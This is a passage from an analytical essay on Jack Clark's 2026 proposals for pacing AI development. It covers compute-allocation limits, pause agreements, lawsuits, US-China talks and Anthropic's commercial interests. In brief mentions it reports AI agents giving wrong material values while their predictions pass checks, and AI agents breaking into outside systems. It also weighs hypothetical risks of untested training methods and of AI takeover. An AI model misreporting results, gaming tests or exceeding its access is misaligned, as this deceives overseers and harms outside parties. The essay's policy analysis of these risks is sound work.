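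Clark's own company was already under this pressure. In a lecture at Oxford in May, published in full in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he said Anthropic's staff were trying to get out of their AI systems' way because "often it is the humans that are slowing them down". Strict oversight means accepting that delay in some kinds of work, though he did not say how many.

### How much people need to understand

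Clark also asked, "for what parts of scientific progress do we want to have true understanding?" He expected that within a few years AI systems would invent scientific instruments suited to the way machines work, and he wondered whether people would need to understand the instruments. He said only that the answer would be subtle.

People already use many things they do not understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could see that it worked long before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered how it relieves pain in 1971. A computer-checked proof is an even easier case, because a mathematician can rely on the theorem without following the argument, and the only loss is intellectual, with no harm to anyone.

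An instrument that nobody understands is riskier because its users can test it on samples with known properties but cannot be sure how it behaves outside that range. Good test results can also hide a mistake. In the heated-plate experiments described earlier, AI agents predicted the next measurement correctly while reporting wrong values for the material.

Understanding matters most in AI research, because errors there can carry over into later systems. Suppose an AI system finds a training method that raises test scores for reasons no one can explain. The method may change how the model behaves in situations the tests do not cover, and the developer may then use that model to help build the next one. A sensible policy would require that people can explain why such a method works before a company uses it in a frontier model, but would not require the same for a new battery material that has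 passed its safety tests.

Such a requirement would also slow development. If an AI company makes one major advance every three months, and people need another three months to explain each one before the next can begin, the company's pace halves. In AI research, the choice about understanding largely determines the pace, although Clark presented the two as separate choices.

### Using today's AI and making stronger AI

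In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro considered a future in which AI stops improving but continues to spread. They thought this was unlikely, but expected major changes even if it happened. They also said it would give governments the most time to adapt. Much of what Clark wants countries to build would be useful in that future too.

If AI development slowed, GDP would not reach Clark's figure of $44 trillion in 2030. The simplified version of the working paper's model, in which displaced workers find new jobs at once, gives a rough estimate. Suppose AI can still affect only 14 percent of work in 2030, as in mid-2026, and is no more productive at it, but people use it for 60 percent of that work, as in the extreme scenario. AI then does 8.4 percent of all work, and GDP is about 8 percent above the no-AI path, or roughly $36 trillion.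 This is probably too low, since people had not yet found all the uses of the AI they had in 2026. Even so, it shows that reaching $44 trillion requires much stronger AI within four years, while Clark was asking the world to develop AI more slowly.

Keeping the two kinds of progress apart is difficult because the same chips can serve customers or train new models. One solution is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests reserving at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company must publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Auditors with access to the companies would check the figures.

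A limit set as a fixed share of computing power becomes less restrictive as data centres multiply. If a company uses half its computing power to develop stronger models, a rule that cuts this to 5 percent reduces the amount tenfold. But if the company triples its total capacity every year, it will be back to the original amount in just over two years. The restraint lasts longer if the regulator also limits the absolute amount, or lowers the share as capacity grows.

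Another gap is that an AI company could pay an outside firm to produce training data with the AI company's models, and the computing would count as customer use. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid AI companies from buying such data or training on their customers' data. The same problem would arise if a customer used virtual scientists to do AI research. By Clark's argument, systems that are good at science should also be good at AI research.

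Laboratories and clinical trial sites are easier to separate from AI development. A robot that tests battery materials cannot train a frontier model, although its measurements might help train one in chemistry. A country could build laboratories and trial sites without speeding up the AI race much, but it would need a rule about how new data centres and power stations are used. Clark proposed no such rule. He had asked at Oxford whether the market alone should determine how scarce computing power is used, but he was thinking of giving more of it to science.

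The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would avoid the problem by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centres. This would slow the development of stronger AI, but also the spread of existing AI to the hospitals, schools and laboratories that Clark hopes will use it.

### What a slower pace would require

Clark had said for months that he would like to slow down. At Oxford he said that giving people more time would probably be a good thing if there were an "elegant" way to do it, but that companies and countries were too caught up in competing with one another. In June, he and Favaro wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

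In July Clark signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. In it, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, not to slow down immediately. Clark wrote in *Import AI 467* that some levels of machine intelligence might for now be too dangerous to pursue.

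Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing, even when it can see that the others have slowed down. If Anthropic's promise is sincere, it would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone, which game theorists call an assurance game. Reliable proof that the others have slowed is enough to solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires someone to punish the companies that keep racing.

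Favaro and Clark's essay supports both descriptions. They promise to join a slowdown that they can verify, but warn that whoever secretly continues "could inherit the lead". Anthropic would also be tempted to continue in secret, so a serious agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

#### Who decides

The companies could set the pace themselves. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the signatories called on them to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. But American competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, reported that four subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The companies would face much less legal risk if a government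 ordered or authorised the slowdown.

Anthropic wants to give the government power over the deployment of dangerous models, but that may not be enough to slow AI development. If deployment means release to customers, a company could still use an unreleased model to do AI research, which is where Clark sees the greatest danger of losing control.

#### What to measure

The AI Futures Project suggests several possible limits besides the division of computing power. A regulator could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would be fairly simple to define, or limit how capable a company's best model may be. A limit on how much a company's progress may speed up would be easier to dispute. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, so if the limit were 1.5, a company and its accuser could each find a reasonable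 method that supported their case.

The most direct limit would be on risk. In one of the group's examples, outside assessors allow each company a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that limit would together have about a 30 percent chance of causing one within a year. The group concedes that this risk is enormous by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the 1 percent figure because it thinks an unrestricted race would be even more dangerous.

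Most of the necessary institutions do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for detailing how federal law would override state law but leaving policymakers to work out the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors.

#### How to bind rivals

Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with an agreed trigger and end, and someone to settle disputes. They cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but noted that such inspection systems took decades to build and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Clark expected full recursive self-improvement to become possible in 2027, which would leave about a year to arrange a pause before then.

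One country could start slowing AI development alone. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. This means a modest slowdown would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than it first appears, but the effect would not last long if Chinese companies could keep advancing without copying.

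### Three proposals from autumn 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is much stricter than anything Clark requested. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that some employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

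The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in a broad range of tasks. At Oxford, Clark described existing AI as smarter and more capable than most individual people. If he is right, the ban might cover products already on sale. It would almost certainly cover the virtual scientists he told the IMF to prepare for.

On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups also relied on executives' own warnings and called recursive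 self-improvement an unlawful business practice. A victory would bind only these five companies, so their foreign competitors could continue. Clark and Favaro feared this outcome from a partial slowdown. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX also faced a separate lawsuit alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development.

An agreement between the United States and China could bind companies in both countries, but talks had produced little by December. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with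 AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Nothing made public about the talks limits how fast either country develops AI.

### The case against slowing down

The most serious moral objection to a slowdown could be that it delays treatments for disease. A drug discovered a year later reaches patients a year later, even if its trials take a decade. But scientists could keep using existing AI during a pause in developing stronger systems. Suppose existing systems help find 10 promising drugs a year and the next generation would help find 20. A one-year pause would then mean finding 10 fewer drugs. If there are only enough hospitals and volunteers to test 12 of that year's drugs, it would mean testing two fewer. Building more trial capacity, as Clark wants, would therefore mean that a pause delays more drugs.

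A pause could still do more good than harm. If it led to a million extra deaths from disease, and loss of control over AI could kill all eight billion people alive, lowering that risk by one in 8,000 would save as many lives on average. People who think the risk is real will readily accept that trade-off. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, the delay would have little benefit.

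A pause could also increase the danger if the most careful companies stopped and the least careful caught up and built the same technology. Axios reported that American companies and officials also feared losing the lead to China, and that about 40 percent of the stock market depended on optimism about AI. A sudden pause might cause the kind of financial crash that the working paper leaves out, and the lost tax revenue would make it harder to pay for Clark's laboratories.

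The AI Futures Project supports slowing down, but expects a constant limit on computing power to gain most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when a mistake could do more damage and better AI could help with safety research. This is an argument for building the capacity for a slowdown early and using it later, which is close to what Clark signed in July. The approach works only if someone can recognise the right moment to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that moment was near. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that no company had made AI safe enough to continue at full speed "for much longer".

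### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic planned its share offering for November. According to 财联社, its expected valuation had recently fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. Most of Clark's $15.5 billion fortune was presumably in Anthropic shares, so a 10 percent change in their price would make him about $1.5 billion richer or poorer.

Two weeks after the lecture, a securities filing disclosed that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put the company's quarterly revenue at $17 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic needs much higher sales. Clark's audience did not have the $895 billion figure when he urged governments to invest in AI infrastructure.

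His requests would affect Anthropic in different ways:

| Request | Likely effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| More electricity and data centres | Cheaper and more plentiful computing |
| More laboratories and robots | More customers for AI that runs experiments |
| Faster routes to the clinic | More demand from drug companies |
| Strict oversight of biology | Higher costs and some lost sales |
| Rules for AI-driven AI research | Slower research, but less danger if rivals face the same rules |
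| A slower pace of development | A safer place among the leaders, but slower growth |

Commercial interest explains the first three requests well. It explains the others less well, though critics dispute this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals would bring new accusations that it uses strict rules to lock in its dominance or frightening forecasts as marketing. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University, noted that the call for a pause came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering. But Clark had said at Oxford before that filing that slowing down would probably be good.

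The accusation about dominance is partly right. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt small companies, since they apply only to very large models from developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The burden would be greatest for a company just above the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of the company's revenue but only 0.03 percent of Anthropic's. The rules would therefore protect Anthropic more from medium-sized challengers than from start-ups, and hardly at all from Google.

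Anthropic's record on restraint is a better reason for doubt. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the company promised in 2023 to pause if its technology outran its safeguards. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic replaced that commitment with non-binding goals in February 2026, arguing that a company that stops alone only lets less careful ones take the lead. That argument may be correct, but Anthropic dropped a promise it could have kept alone and now offers one that requires nothing of it until its competitors agree. The AI Daily Brief summarises a similar complaint about the July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

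In the note he published with the lecture, Clark wrote that he took his responsibility extremely seriously and was trying "to be clear about my own culpability". This admission is unusually frank for a company executive, but it concerns the consequences of his work, not his financial interest. The prepared text mentions neither the share offering nor his holdings.

Clark's admission of responsibility and his financial motive tell a listener little about the forecast. He would probably have made the admission if he were sincere, but he might also have made it if he only wanted to sell shares, because candour makes a speaker more persuasive. His wealth does not make the mathematical proofs false. It matters most where the audience had to rely on his judgement, as when he chose the $44 trillion scenario over two smaller ones from the same model.

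Listeners could learn more from actions that hurt Anthropic's business. If the company accepted a binding limit on its own AI research before its competitors did, or supported a rule that clearly cut its sales, the commercial explanation would become much weaker. People can also check some of Clark's predictions without judging his motives. At Oxford, for example, he said that two-legged robots would begin doing useful work alongside human tradespeople in April 2028.
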